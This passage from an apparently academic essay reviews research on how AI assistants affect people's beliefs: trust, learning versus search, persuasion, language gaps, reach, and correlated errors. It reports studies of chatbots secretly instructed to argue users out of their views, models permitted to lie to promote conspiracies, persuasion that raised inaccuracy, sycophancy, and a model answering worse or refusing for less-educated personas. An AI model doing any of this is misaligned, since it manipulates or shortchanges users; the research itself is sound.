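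The survey also can't show whether the trust is calibrated, because its 44 percent is a share of people, while the audits' error rates are shares of answers. The survey figure would be the same if 44 percent of users believed everything and the rest believed nothing, or if everyone was careful and 44 percent were satisfied.

In 27 countries, 4 percent of respondents say they always or often click through to the original source from a chatbot, compared with 19 percent from search engines and 17 percent from social media. These shares include people who never use the tool in question, and only 9 percent of respondents use chatbots for news. Dividing the 4 percent by the 9 percent, and allowing for rounding, gives a much higher rate among people who use chatbots for news, with between about 37 and 53 percent of them saying they always or often click through.

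The Institute warns that people may exaggerate how often they click, and early users of chatbots for news are unusually interested in news. Still, it is encouraging that chatbot users are more likely than users of search or social media to say they click to verify the news or find out about the source. But a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a news source is, so the assistant is judging the sources that people might use to check it.

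### What people learn compared with a web search

To find out how using an assistant changes people's beliefs, researchers have to measure those beliefs before and after, and do the same for people who used something else. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 1,147 people in Britain. Each participant rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 on a seven-point scale. They then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated the statements again. The other two topics showed how much ratings changed without any research.

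Research increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones, and the effect was almost the same with a chatbot as with a search engine. On the statistical model's scale, research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed this by 0.02. People with chatbots finished both research tasks in about 18 minutes on average, compared with about 20 for people with search engines.

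Most audits lack this comparison with a realistic alternative, but the result is less precise than the title implies. The plausible range for the difference between the tools runs from −0.09 to 0.13, so the gain from a chatbot could be anywhere from about a third smaller to about half larger than the gain from a search engine. Researchers usually call two treatments equivalent only if this whole range falls within a band of negligible differences, and here the range was wider than the band. People in the experiment did learn from chatbots, and there was no sign that they learned less than from search engines, but a moderate difference can't be ruled out.

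Much accurate text on these topics also existed before the models were trained. The voting audits found more mistakes on recent and local rules, where a chatbot might do worse than a search engine. Luettgau and colleagues add that they didn't test the newest chatbots, which can search the web, and that most search engines now offer AI summaries.

Two American experiments found something similar. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey assigned people to use ChatGPT, use Google or get no help, and tested them on crime rates and vaccine safety. Those who used ChatGPT learned more than those with no help, but not substantially more than those who used Google.

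An assistant can do better than this if it has a good source to draw on. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built a chatbot called BallotBot that had access to California's official guide to the referendums of November 2024. They randomly assigned voters to use either the chatbot or a digital version of a traditional guide. The chatbot improved voters' answers to in-depth questions and made them less overconfident, both of which would improve their Brier scores. The comparison was demanding, because an official guide is better than what most voters would find by searching. But BallotBot was given the right document, which an ordinary assistant has to find.

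### What happens when the advice is wrong

Averages over mostly accurate answers don't show how people respond to errors. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) used five experiments with 3,132 participants in total to isolate this response. They wrote difficult questions on which the AI's advice would be wrong, and always let participants decline to answer.

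When AI was available, hardly anyone declined to answer. Participants were right about a third as often as people without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. The effect was the same whether they had asked for the AI's advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested. When correct answers earned a reward and wrong ones a penalty, participants sought and followed the advice less, answered more accurately and declined more often, though still far less often than people without AI.

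On the all-or-nothing scale, each person who moves from "I don't know" to a wrong answer loses half a point. The experiments don't measure how often this happens in everyday use, because the advice was wrong by design. With an assistant that is usually right, the same readiness to answer would turn many cases of "I don't know" into true beliefs. But the results do show that wrong advice largely removed the protection people might have had from recognizing that they didn't know. Users may keep that recognition if the assistant declines to answer, so abstention may be worth more than a count of avoided errors suggests.

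Experts also defer to AI, at least on matters of judgment. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal inference (working out from data what causes what) an AI agent to help them analyse a dataset and recommend a policy. At four points the specialists had to choose between two defensible methods, and a coin flip determined which one the agent favoured. They chose the agent's method 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. When later asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer.

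Both methods were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and the specialists might resist an agent that recommended a bad method. It is more worrying that their own accounts didn't reveal the agent's influence. A person who doesn't realise that a belief came from an assistant has no reason to revise it when she learns that the assistant was unreliable. Surveys that ask people how much they rely on AI will probably also miss some of this reliance.

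### Facts persuade, and so do false claims

Some of the best evidence that an assistant can correct false beliefs comes from dialogues about conspiracy theories. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with an AI model that argued against it. The dialogues reduced belief in the theories by 0.79 standard deviations in one comparison and 1.15 in another. These effects are unusually large, and many psychologists had thought that such beliefs served needs other than accuracy and would hardly respond to evidence. Boissin and colleagues reported in 2025 that such dialogues worked even when participants thought the AI was a human.

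In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to explain the effect by removing one feature of the dialogue at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 believers. The effect was about as large when they told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, told the AI to inform instead of persuade, or roughly halved the length of its replies. Only removing the facts clearly weakened it. An AI that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument reduced belief by 3.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10.9 for the standard dialogue. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points between versions, so the other features may have had smaller effects.

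In the second experiment, which used the newer GPT-5.2, average belief in the theory fell from 80.5 to 65.9, compared with a drop of 1.4 points among people who chatted about something else. If the theories were false, participants' average confidence in the truth rose from about 0.20 to 0.34. This is a large gain for one conversation, but even a well-informed rebuttal moved participants, on average, less than a fifth of the way to full confidence in the truth, and most still thought the theory was more likely true than false.

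AI persuasion does not necessarily favour the truth, even if facts are what make it persuasive. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed AI models to argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it, and allowed the models to lie. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than those who heard the case against.

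Material that looks like evidence is apparently what persuades people. But arguments against the conspiracy theories produced more of the very large changes in belief, and later corrections undid the effect of the false arguments. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. These safeguards change what the model writes, which matters because users were poor at telling true arguments from false ones.

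*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied the same problem on a much larger scale. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models that tried to persuade them. The researchers then checked 466,769 of the models' claims using a separate AI rater, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 percent as more accurate than inaccurate.

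Models were most persuasive when they made the most checkable claims. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence raised their effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, but it also made some of them less accurate. With this instruction, 62 percent of the claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. When the researchers combined the most persuasive conditions, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7 percent were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16 percent across all conditions. That is about 6.6 false claims and 15.5 true ones per conversation, compared with about 0.9 false and 4.7 true.

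The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the number of claims a persuader makes also seems to explain much of AI's advantage over expert humans, and predicts which humans persuade best. A company that trained an assistant to be convincing could therefore make it less truthful without intending to.

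Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far people's agreement with political opinions shifted. Many of those opinions have no true answer, so the results don't show whether people moved towards the truth. In a further experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be persuasive or to flatter users' existing views, and found no effect on belief in true and false statements. The two sets of results appear to conflict, possibly because opinions are easier to shift than beliefs about specific facts, particularly when people have set out to research those facts.

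Warning people is an obvious remedy. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning gave some protection to participants who read it before talking to a model that tried to change their views. In *Just the Facts*, however, telling people about the AI's aim did not detectably weaken its rebuttals of conspiracy theories. Warnings would be very valuable if they generally reduced the influence of false arguments but not true ones, whereas a warning that makes people doubt everything equally has the same result as the second row of the table. To tell which effect a warning has, researchers would have to test it in the same experiment on an assistant that is right and on one that is wrong.

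Together, the experiments suggest that accurate answers are necessary for accurate beliefs but often not enough. When people have no firm view, as with Marcoccia and colleagues' difficult questions, they mostly adopt what the assistant tells them, so their beliefs are about as accurate as its answers. When they already hold a firm view, they move only part of the way toward the assistant's answer. In both situations, people showed little ability to reject the assistant's errors while accepting its truths.

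### Weeks instead of minutes

Most of these studies paid people to have one conversation on a topic that the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much this matters. They built a chatbot with web search and other features of commercial products, and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks without any manipulation. Over the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. At the end, some of those who had used the normal version had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

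The single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. Eight weeks of covert argument moved them by 0.034, about a tenth as much, mainly because basic income seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen, the chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the covert group never saw it mentioned. Those who did see an argument also moved much less than people in the open conversation, probably because a passing remark contains far less information than a sustained discussion.

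The same reasoning applies to corrections. Velez and colleagues cite an average reduction in belief of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of AI dialogues about conspiracy theories. The researchers arranged those dialogues, and believers may never start one on their own. The effect on the public would be the effect of a dialogue multiplied by the share of believers who have one, and nobody has measured that share. This is less of a problem for trials of political learning, because people who look something up have chosen the subject themselves.

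Participants with the secretly biased chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less willing to keep using it. Weeks of use may therefore reveal a slant that one answer would not. But these participants trusted the platform as much as the others did and used it about as often, so their suspicion had little practical effect within eight weeks.

Effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of the original change in opinion remained after a month. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, about 60 percent of a change in attitudes to social media remained after three weeks. These figures are for a single conversation. Someone who consults an assistant every day may hear the same claim again before the first effect has worn off, or hear it corrected.

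Habits are even harder to study. After a hundred good answers, a user may reasonably stop checking and then miss the next error, or may catch a few mistakes and learn which subjects to be careful about. In the four weeks before the covert arguments began, participants' average trust in Velez and colleagues' platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers had no comparison group and were paying people to use the platform, so the rise is weak evidence that using an assistant makes people trust it more. It also doesn't show whether the extra trust was deserved. To learn that, researchers would need to follow people for a year or more, record which answers they believed and which they checked, and grade those answers. The companies would probably replace the models several times before such a study ended, so users would have to keep relearning how far to trust them.

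## Fecundity: how many people gain, and who is left out

An assistant can inform only the people who use it, however well they judge its answers. Companies publish the number of users, which is easier to count and usually larger than the number who gain true beliefs. OpenAI's consumer product lead said in November 2026 that ChatGPT had reached 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the research firm Sacra. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October. Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users* gives a similar figure for AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search engine. We can't add these numbers because many people use several products. The monthly figures also include people who open an app once a month just to make a picture.

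### News, curiosity and practical advice

Assistants are still a minor source of news. The Reuters Institute (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Ten percent used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7 percent a year earlier, and only 1 percent called AI their main source. Weekly use was 17 percent in the youngest age group and 5 percent in the oldest. The Reuters Institute attributes the growth largely to parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* reports that chatbot use for news reached 12 percent in Greece and 14 percent in South Korea but did not rise in Britain or the United States.

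Far more people use AI assistants to look up information than to get news. In six countries in 2025, 24 percent of people used AI weekly to seek information and 6 percent used it weekly for news, according to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025). Michigan Public (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 51 percent of Americans said they use AI to research things they are curious about.

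Records of what people type show more precisely what they want. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) uses a language model to sort a million messages a month by topic, all sent by adults from personal accounts. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that practical guidance was the largest topic in September 2026, at 28.1 percent. This topic covers how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and questions about health and fitness. Writing made up 21.4 percent. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, reports that about one message in five was classed as seeking information. That share probably understates how often people ask factual questions, because a question about a sprained ankle counts as practical guidance but can have a right answer.

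An earlier study, Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*, reports that in mid-2025 more than 700 million weekly users sent about 18 billion messages a week, and that 24 percent of use was information-seeking. The average user therefore sent roughly six information-seeking messages a week.

So "primary source" is the wrong description of chatbots when people want news. It fits better for explanations, study help and how-to advice, at least among regular users, although message counts don't show where else those users look. When the Reuters Institute asked people why they use chatbots for news, only 24 percent said a chatbot was the first place they go for most things. These respondents are unusually keen users, so the share in the whole population must be much lower.

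### Languages and countries

More than half of ChatGPT's active users write mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), and the fastest relative growth since 2023 has been in Africa and Asia. An accuracy score measured in English is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the answers most users get.

An assistant can fail a Yorùbá speaker in Nigeria because it handles Yorùbá badly or because it has little information about Nigeria. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes. Native speakers wrote 100 questions, mostly about population and health statistics, in four Nigerian languages and translated them into English. The researchers asked eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, the same questions about Nigeria, Britain and the United States.

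| Country asked about | Right answers in English | Right answers in Yorùbá | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50.2% | 26.6% | 47% |
| Britain | 49.2% | 27.5% | 44% |
| Nigeria | 20.1% | 11.2% | 44% |

In English, accuracy was about 30 percentage points lower on questions about Nigeria than on questions about Britain or the United States. On the Nigerian questions, accuracy was 9 points lower in Yorùbá than in English. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge matters more than language, and that language matters most where a model knows more. This is true in percentage points, but as a proportion, the loss from using Yorùbá was about the same for each country, at nearly half of the right answers.

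Models also vary widely around these averages. Claude Opus 5 got 28 percent of the Nigerian questions right in English and 24 percent in Yorùbá, while Mistral Large 3 fell from 17 to 2 percent. The best models have largely closed the language gap on these questions, but not the gap between countries. No model got more than 31 percent of the Nigerian questions right in any language, while the three strongest scored 66 to 79 percent on Britain and the United States.

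The subject matters just as much. On English questions about all 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 was right 98 percent of the time about politics, 96 percent about culture and 26 percent about statistics. Few people ask an assistant for a national fertility rate, so the low scores are weak evidence about everyday questions. In addition, 81 of the 100 Nigerian items came from a single survey report. Afolabi and colleagues suspect that the numbers are hard to learn because they are in PDF tables, and that looking them up would work better than more training.

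But looking things up doesn't remove the language gap. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes an audit of six commercial chatbots on current news from six regional services. Average accuracy was 79.3 percent in Hindi and between 88.9 and 91.3 percent in the other five. Every model did worst in Hindi, and most errors came from finding the wrong material rather than from faulty reasoning. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's voting audit found a similar drop from English to Spanish, even though Spanish is widely used.

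In medicine, the choice of model can matter a lot to these users. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages. In Thai, Swahili and Zulu, the proprietary models averaged between 79 and 84 percent, while no open or specialised medical model exceeded 60 percent. A clinic that picks a free medical model to save money could lose much of the benefit.

Speakers of some languages also get fewer sources to check an answer against. *Sources of Truth* (2026) counted the sources that AI products cited when answering questions about mental health. ChatGPT averaged 17.5 sources in English and 4.3 in Twi, a language of Ghana, and a third of its Twi answers cited none. Perplexity averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 in each of the seven languages tested, so the shortage of sources seems to depend on the product as well as on what exists online.

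### Dialect and apparent education

The evidence on dialect is older and weaker. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) rewrote test questions in several varieties of English. On questions a model had answered correctly in standard American English, accuracy fell by 5 to 20 points when they were reworded in African American or Singaporean English. This method exaggerates the loss because some of the original answers were lucky guesses, so even a neutral rewording would have lowered the score. The models were also small, such as Gemma-2B. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) found in *Lost in Translation* that 34 open models gave worse responses to less fluent English, but they studied writing tasks, not questions of fact.

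The most disturbing result is that a model can answer less accurately when the user seems poorly educated. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models multiple-choice questions with and without a short biography of the supposed user. Claude 3 Opus got 95.6 percent of science questions right with no biography, 94.8 percent for a highly educated Iranian, 91.7 percent for an American with little schooling, and 69.3 percent for an Iranian with little schooling. GPT-4's scores barely changed.

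Claude refused to answer some questions that it otherwise answered correctly. It correctly answered a question about nuclear bombs when it knew nothing about the user, but told a villager from Russia that it was not comfortable discussing weapons and suggested talking about fishing. On Goldman's ranking, a refusal does less harm than a falsehood, but the user still misses a truth that other people receive.

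These models are long out of date, and the biographies were caricatures that few real users would type. Later evidence is mixed. *Who's Asking?* (2025) found that Claude models were less accurate for users who said they had a basic reading level. But in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), changing the user's stated identity moved the accuracy of leading models by at most 0.8 points. That test covered only one subject, so it doesn't show that the problem is gone.

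The problem may also have changed form now that many assistants remember things about their users. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) reports that a saved style preference can lead an assistant to leave safety information out of its answers to later, unrelated questions. A test that counts only false statements would miss these omissions.

### Free and paid versions

OpenAI's *Accelerating the next phase of AI* reports more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million subscribers, so about one user in eighteen was paying. Most people use the free version, and free models did worse than paid ones in Saturn's test of financial questions.

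The difference can also appear partway through a conversation. In June 2026, Michigan Public reported that free users could send ChatGPT's default model ten messages every five hours before being switched to a weaker one. Most people probably stay below this limit on most days, since the average weekly user sent three or four messages a day, based on the 2025 figures. The limit affects people who ask a lot at once, such as someone working through a diagnosis or a tax form, and they may rely on the answers more than most.

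### What reach does to errors

A source with more users spreads more truths and more falsehoods. The table compares two hypothetical assistants whose users each ask 100 questions a year and believe every answer.

| | Users | Right answers before | Right answers after | True beliefs lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large assistant | 1 billion | 90% | 89% | 1 billion |
| Small assistant | 1 million | 90% | 50% | 40 million |

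Users lose 25 times as many true beliefs from the large assistant's slight decline as from the small one's collapse. Even if the small assistant became wrong about everything, its users would lose only 90 million. In this example users believe whatever they read, so a false belief replaces each true one they lose, and many of them may end up with the same false belief.

Each user of the small assistant is much worse off, with 40 more false beliefs a year instead of one. She might well notice, but hardly anybody would notice one extra mistake in a hundred, and auditors would probably miss it too. They would need nearly 15,000 graded answers before the change and as many after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90 to 89 percent at the usual standard of significance. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue graded only 150 ordinary answers per model in English.

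A source with wide reach can do either good or harm overall. If the large assistant's users would otherwise have searched the web and been right 89.5 percent of the time, an assistant that is 90 percent accurate gives them half a billion more true beliefs a year, while one that is 89 percent accurate leaves them with half a billion fewer. When an assistant is only slightly better than the alternative, small changes to the model can turn a very large gain into a very large loss.

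### Who the gains go to

Like Goldman's average, a total of this kind doesn't show who gains. One assistant might give each of a billion people two extra true beliefs, while another gives 100 million people 29 each and leaves the other 900 million with one fewer each. Both produce a net gain of two billion true beliefs, but the second leaves nine users in ten worse off. Fecundity, which counts the people who gain, distinguishes the two assistants, but it doesn't measure how much each person gains or account for those who lose.

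Speakers of less common languages can gain more from an assistant than English speakers do, even when it scores lower on accuracy tests in their languages. Suppose an English speaker's web searches are right 88 percent of the time and her assistant is right 90 percent of the time. On the all-or-nothing scale, where an unanswered question scores half a point, she gains two points per hundred questions by switching. A Swahili speaker with nowhere else to ask starts at 50 points. If her assistant is right 80 percent of the time, roughly the accuracy of the proprietary models in *HealMed*, she gains 30 points. If it is right 40 percent of the time and she believes everything it tells her, she loses ten.

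Health questions may often come from people in her position. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reports that seven in ten of these conversations happen outside normal clinic hours, and that some come from areas far from any hospital. The realistic alternatives at eleven at night are a web search or waiting until morning, so a fairly accurate assistant is more valuable than a comparison with a doctor would suggest. A confident error is also more dangerous, because nobody is there to correct it.

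With news, the benefits probably go first to people who are already well informed. The Reuters Institute found that 19 percent of people who are extremely interested in news use chatbots for it, compared with 7 percent of those who are not very interested. But among those who do use chatbots for news, 30 percent want it made easier to understand, and 33 percent have it translated into the language they prefer. Both uses could help people whom newspapers serve badly, if the answers are as accurate for them as for everyone else. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the before-and-after experiments on political knowledge with people who differ in language and education, and report each group's gain separately.

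## Homogenization: when many people rely on a few models

An assistant with a billion users can give many of them the same false belief at once. People who worry about this often speak of homogenization, the narrowing of what a population reads and believes because many people use the same or similar models. They cite research on whether models use similar wording, select similar facts and views, and make the same mistakes. Similar wording doesn't prevent anyone from having true beliefs, since a thousand people can read the same correct sentence and all be right. Selecting similar facts and views can, because people rarely come to believe a truth that no source shows them. Making the same mistakes, or correlated error, is also harmful because it leaves fewer people able to notice that something is wrong.

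### Similar wording

The best-known evidence comes from requests that have no right answer, such as those for slogans and metaphors. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses to each of 100 such requests from each of more than 70 models. They turned every response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. The average similarity between any two models was between 0.71 and 0.82, where identical texts would score 1. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

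It is hard to tell from these figures alone whether 0.8 is high. Jiang and colleagues compare it with random pairs of responses, which mostly score between 0.1 and 0.2, but the responses in a random pair can be about unrelated subjects, such as a new religion and oxygen. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas, for example by describing time as a river and as a thief. Even these pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61 percent of pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. So the models do repeat themselves, but much less than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

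Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that nobody had collected people's answers to the same requests. In their own sample, 80.5 percent of the models' responses compared time to a river, but people have made that comparison since Heraclitus. They tried a small pilot with human writers but abandoned it because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wenger and Kenett compared models with people on other creative tasks and found that models' responses resemble one another much more than people's do. So models probably write more alike than people, which may be bad for poetry but gives a veritist no reason to object.

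### The same facts and views

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, come closer to what people can learn from models. They had 27 models write about 155 topics in response to 200 differently worded prompts, broke the responses into 70 million separate claims, and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. They then measured diversity with a formula from ecology:

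diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that fall into group i. A model that makes four claims equally often scores 4. If it makes one of them 97 percent of the time and each of the others 1 percent of the time, it scores about 1.2.

The diversity of models' claims has generally increased since late 2022, except in the Qwen family. The most diverse model, GPT-5, scored 2,621 on average, while the top 40 pages from a Google search scored at least 3,110. Giving models search results raised their scores considerably. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones, possibly because they memorize more. Wright and colleagues also compared the claims with Wikipedia in English and in local languages. For five of eight countries, what the models wrote in English about the country's history and public figures matched the English version significantly more than the local one.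 The reverse was not true for any country.

This measure counts both true and false claims, so a model's invented claims can raise its score, and some of the diversity across 40 web pages may come from cranks' false claims. People don't normally read 40 pages or send 200 prompts about one topic, but the scores are relevant here because they describe what a whole population could come across.

For example, suppose a subject has 100 equally useful facts and an answer has room for ten. If 50 people all receive the same ten, they know ten facts between them. If each receives a random ten, they know more than 99 between them on average. Each person learns ten facts either way, so the total veritistic value is the same. But nobody in the first group knows the other 90 facts, so nobody can pass them on or use them to correct anyone else. States United found that ChatGPT's lists of candidates for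 governor usually left somebody out. The lists would do this kind of damage if they always left out the same person.

### The same mistakes

Kim and colleagues studied how often models make the same mistakes, using two large collections of multiple-choice answers, one covering 71 models and the other 349. When two models in the smaller collection both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the larger collection, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with an expected 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they were from different companies.

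Random picking is a weak baseline, though, for the same reason random pairs were for wording. Writers of multiple-choice tests try to include tempting wrong answers, so two students who had never met would also agree on more than a third of their mistakes. An error in the answer key would look like a shared mistake too, and such errors could make up a growing share of the remaining mistakes as models improve. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), one of the few studies to check for this, tested small models on rough numerical estimates and flagged 5.5 percent of the reference answers as possibly wrong. Removing them changed the models' shared errors very little. Averaging 15 models would have reduced the systematic error to about a quarter if their errors had been independent, but in some tests it barely reduced it at all.

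Recent models also tend to make the same mistakes about law, where errors matter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions without web access. On questions that some models got wrong, those models chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Some of these errors came from flaws in the test, because a few questions referred to a document that the models had not received.

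Users share a model's errors only if they believe them. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments most people adopted wrong advice, so users of the same assistant can easily end up making the same mistakes. They can also converge on right answers. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 people to make ten decisions each, drawn from 30 tasks such as estimating a tax bill or dividing money. Participants stated which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, even though 62 percent of the considerations it raised favoured the user's side. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had expected it to push them further apart, because chatbots tend to agree with their users. On tasks with a right answer, the chatbot also improved accuracy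 by 0.12 standard deviations.

Much of this convergence seems to come from information the chatbot provided. On tasks with a right answer, people converged more when the chatbot mentioned a number close to that answer. A veritist should want this kind of homogenization, since everyone who learns the truth about a question ends up with the same belief. But the average gain in accuracy doesn't show whether the people who were still wrong had started to make the same mistake.

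### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, explained in 1785 why mistakes are less harmful when they are independent. His jury theorem concerns a group that decides a yes/no question by majority vote. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives its two conditions, which are that each voter must be right more than half the time and that the voters' errors must be independent. When both conditions hold, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows.

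If five independent sources are each right 80 percent of the time, the majority is right 94.2 percent of the time. That is the sum of the chances that exactly three are right (20.48 percent), exactly four (40.96 percent), and all five (32.77 percent). Five copies of one such source are all right or all wrong, so their majority is right only 80 percent of the time.

Most real sources fall somewhere in between. If the five all repeat a single answer 60 percent of the time and answer independently the rest of the time, their majority is right with probability

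0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.942 = 0.857

or 85.7 percent. Adding more sources of this kind would help very little, because even a million of them would reach only 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 1 = 88 percent.

*Model Capability Dominates* also gives a formula for how many independent votes a group of N correlated voters is worth:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the voters always err together. Eight voters with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. The five partial copies above have a correlation of 0.6 and are equivalent to about 1.5. As N grows, the equivalent number of independent voters rises toward a limit of 1/ρ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine AI models judging other models' work was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.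 The panel did no better than its best member.

For each case, the table also shows how often the average member of the group is right and how often no one in it is right.

| What the five people rely on | Average member right | Majority right | Nobody right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent sources, each right 80% of the time | 80% | 94.2% | 0.03% |
| The same, but repeating one answer 60% of the time | 80% | 85.7% | 12% |
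| One shared source, right 80% of the time | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| One shared source, right 90% of the time | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| One shared source, right 95% of the time | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Two share a source right 90% of the time; three have independent sources right 80% of the time | 84% | 94.4% | 0.08% |

A shared source that is right 95 percent of the time is slightly more accurate than the majority view of the five independent sources. The majority view of seven independent sources would be more accurate still, at 96.7 percent.

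The 90 percent source is the most troubling case. When all five people switch to it from independent sources, each of them is right more often, but their majority is right only 90 percent of the time, down from 94.2. None of them has a reason to switch back, since each would then be wrong more often. The damage depends on how many people switch, as the last row shows. If only two of the five share the better source, the majority is slightly more reliable than before. Once three share it, they outvote the other two, and the majority is only as reliable as their source.

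This loss also depends on people's earlier sources having been independent, which is rarely true. If the five had all repeated one answer 60 percent of the time, their majority would have been right 85.7 percent of the time, and a shared assistant that is right 90 percent of the time would do better. More accurate models can also leave a group better off even if they copy one another more. If five sources are each right 90 percent of the time and all repeat one answer 90 percent of the time, their majority is right 90.9 percent of the time.

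Independence even makes the majority less accurate when people are more often wrong than right, as they may be about a popular misconception. If five independent sources are each right 40 percent of the time, their majority is right only 32 percent of the time.

### What a sum of true beliefs leaves out

The first three rows of the table have the same average, although the majority's accuracy ranges from 80 to 94.2 percent. Goldman's measure gives all three the same expected score because it adds up each person's gain, and the expected value of a sum doesn't depend on whether its parts are correlated. A population's average Brier score has the same limitation.

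Correlated errors do harm when people combine their beliefs, as in a vote. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a question of fact, and each has an 80 percent chance of being right. On average, about 801 of them will be right, whether or not they share a source. If their errors are independent, the majority is almost certain to be right, but if they all take their answer from one assistant, there is a 20 percent chance that everyone votes for the wrong answer. Few real votes are decided by a single fact, but juries, committees and boards often have to settle a question of fact before they can decide anything else.

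Correlation also makes errors harder to discover. A person may drop a false belief when she meets somebody who disagrees and has good evidence. If five people rely on independent sources that are each right 80 percent of the time, at least one person is almost always right and can correct the others. If all five rely on the same source, and it is right 95 percent of the time, then in one case out of 20 they are all wrong and nobody in the group can correct them. The shared source is more accurate than a majority vote of the five independent sources by less than a percentage point, but it is about 150 times as likely to leave everyone wrong.

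Reliance on a few models can also make errors easier to correct. When a popular assistant repeats an error to everyone, an expert is more likely to come across it, and one repair can correct it for all users. A hundred different errors on a hundred obscure websites may never get that attention. But someone has to recognize the error, so this advantage depends on some people continuing to learn about the subject in other ways.

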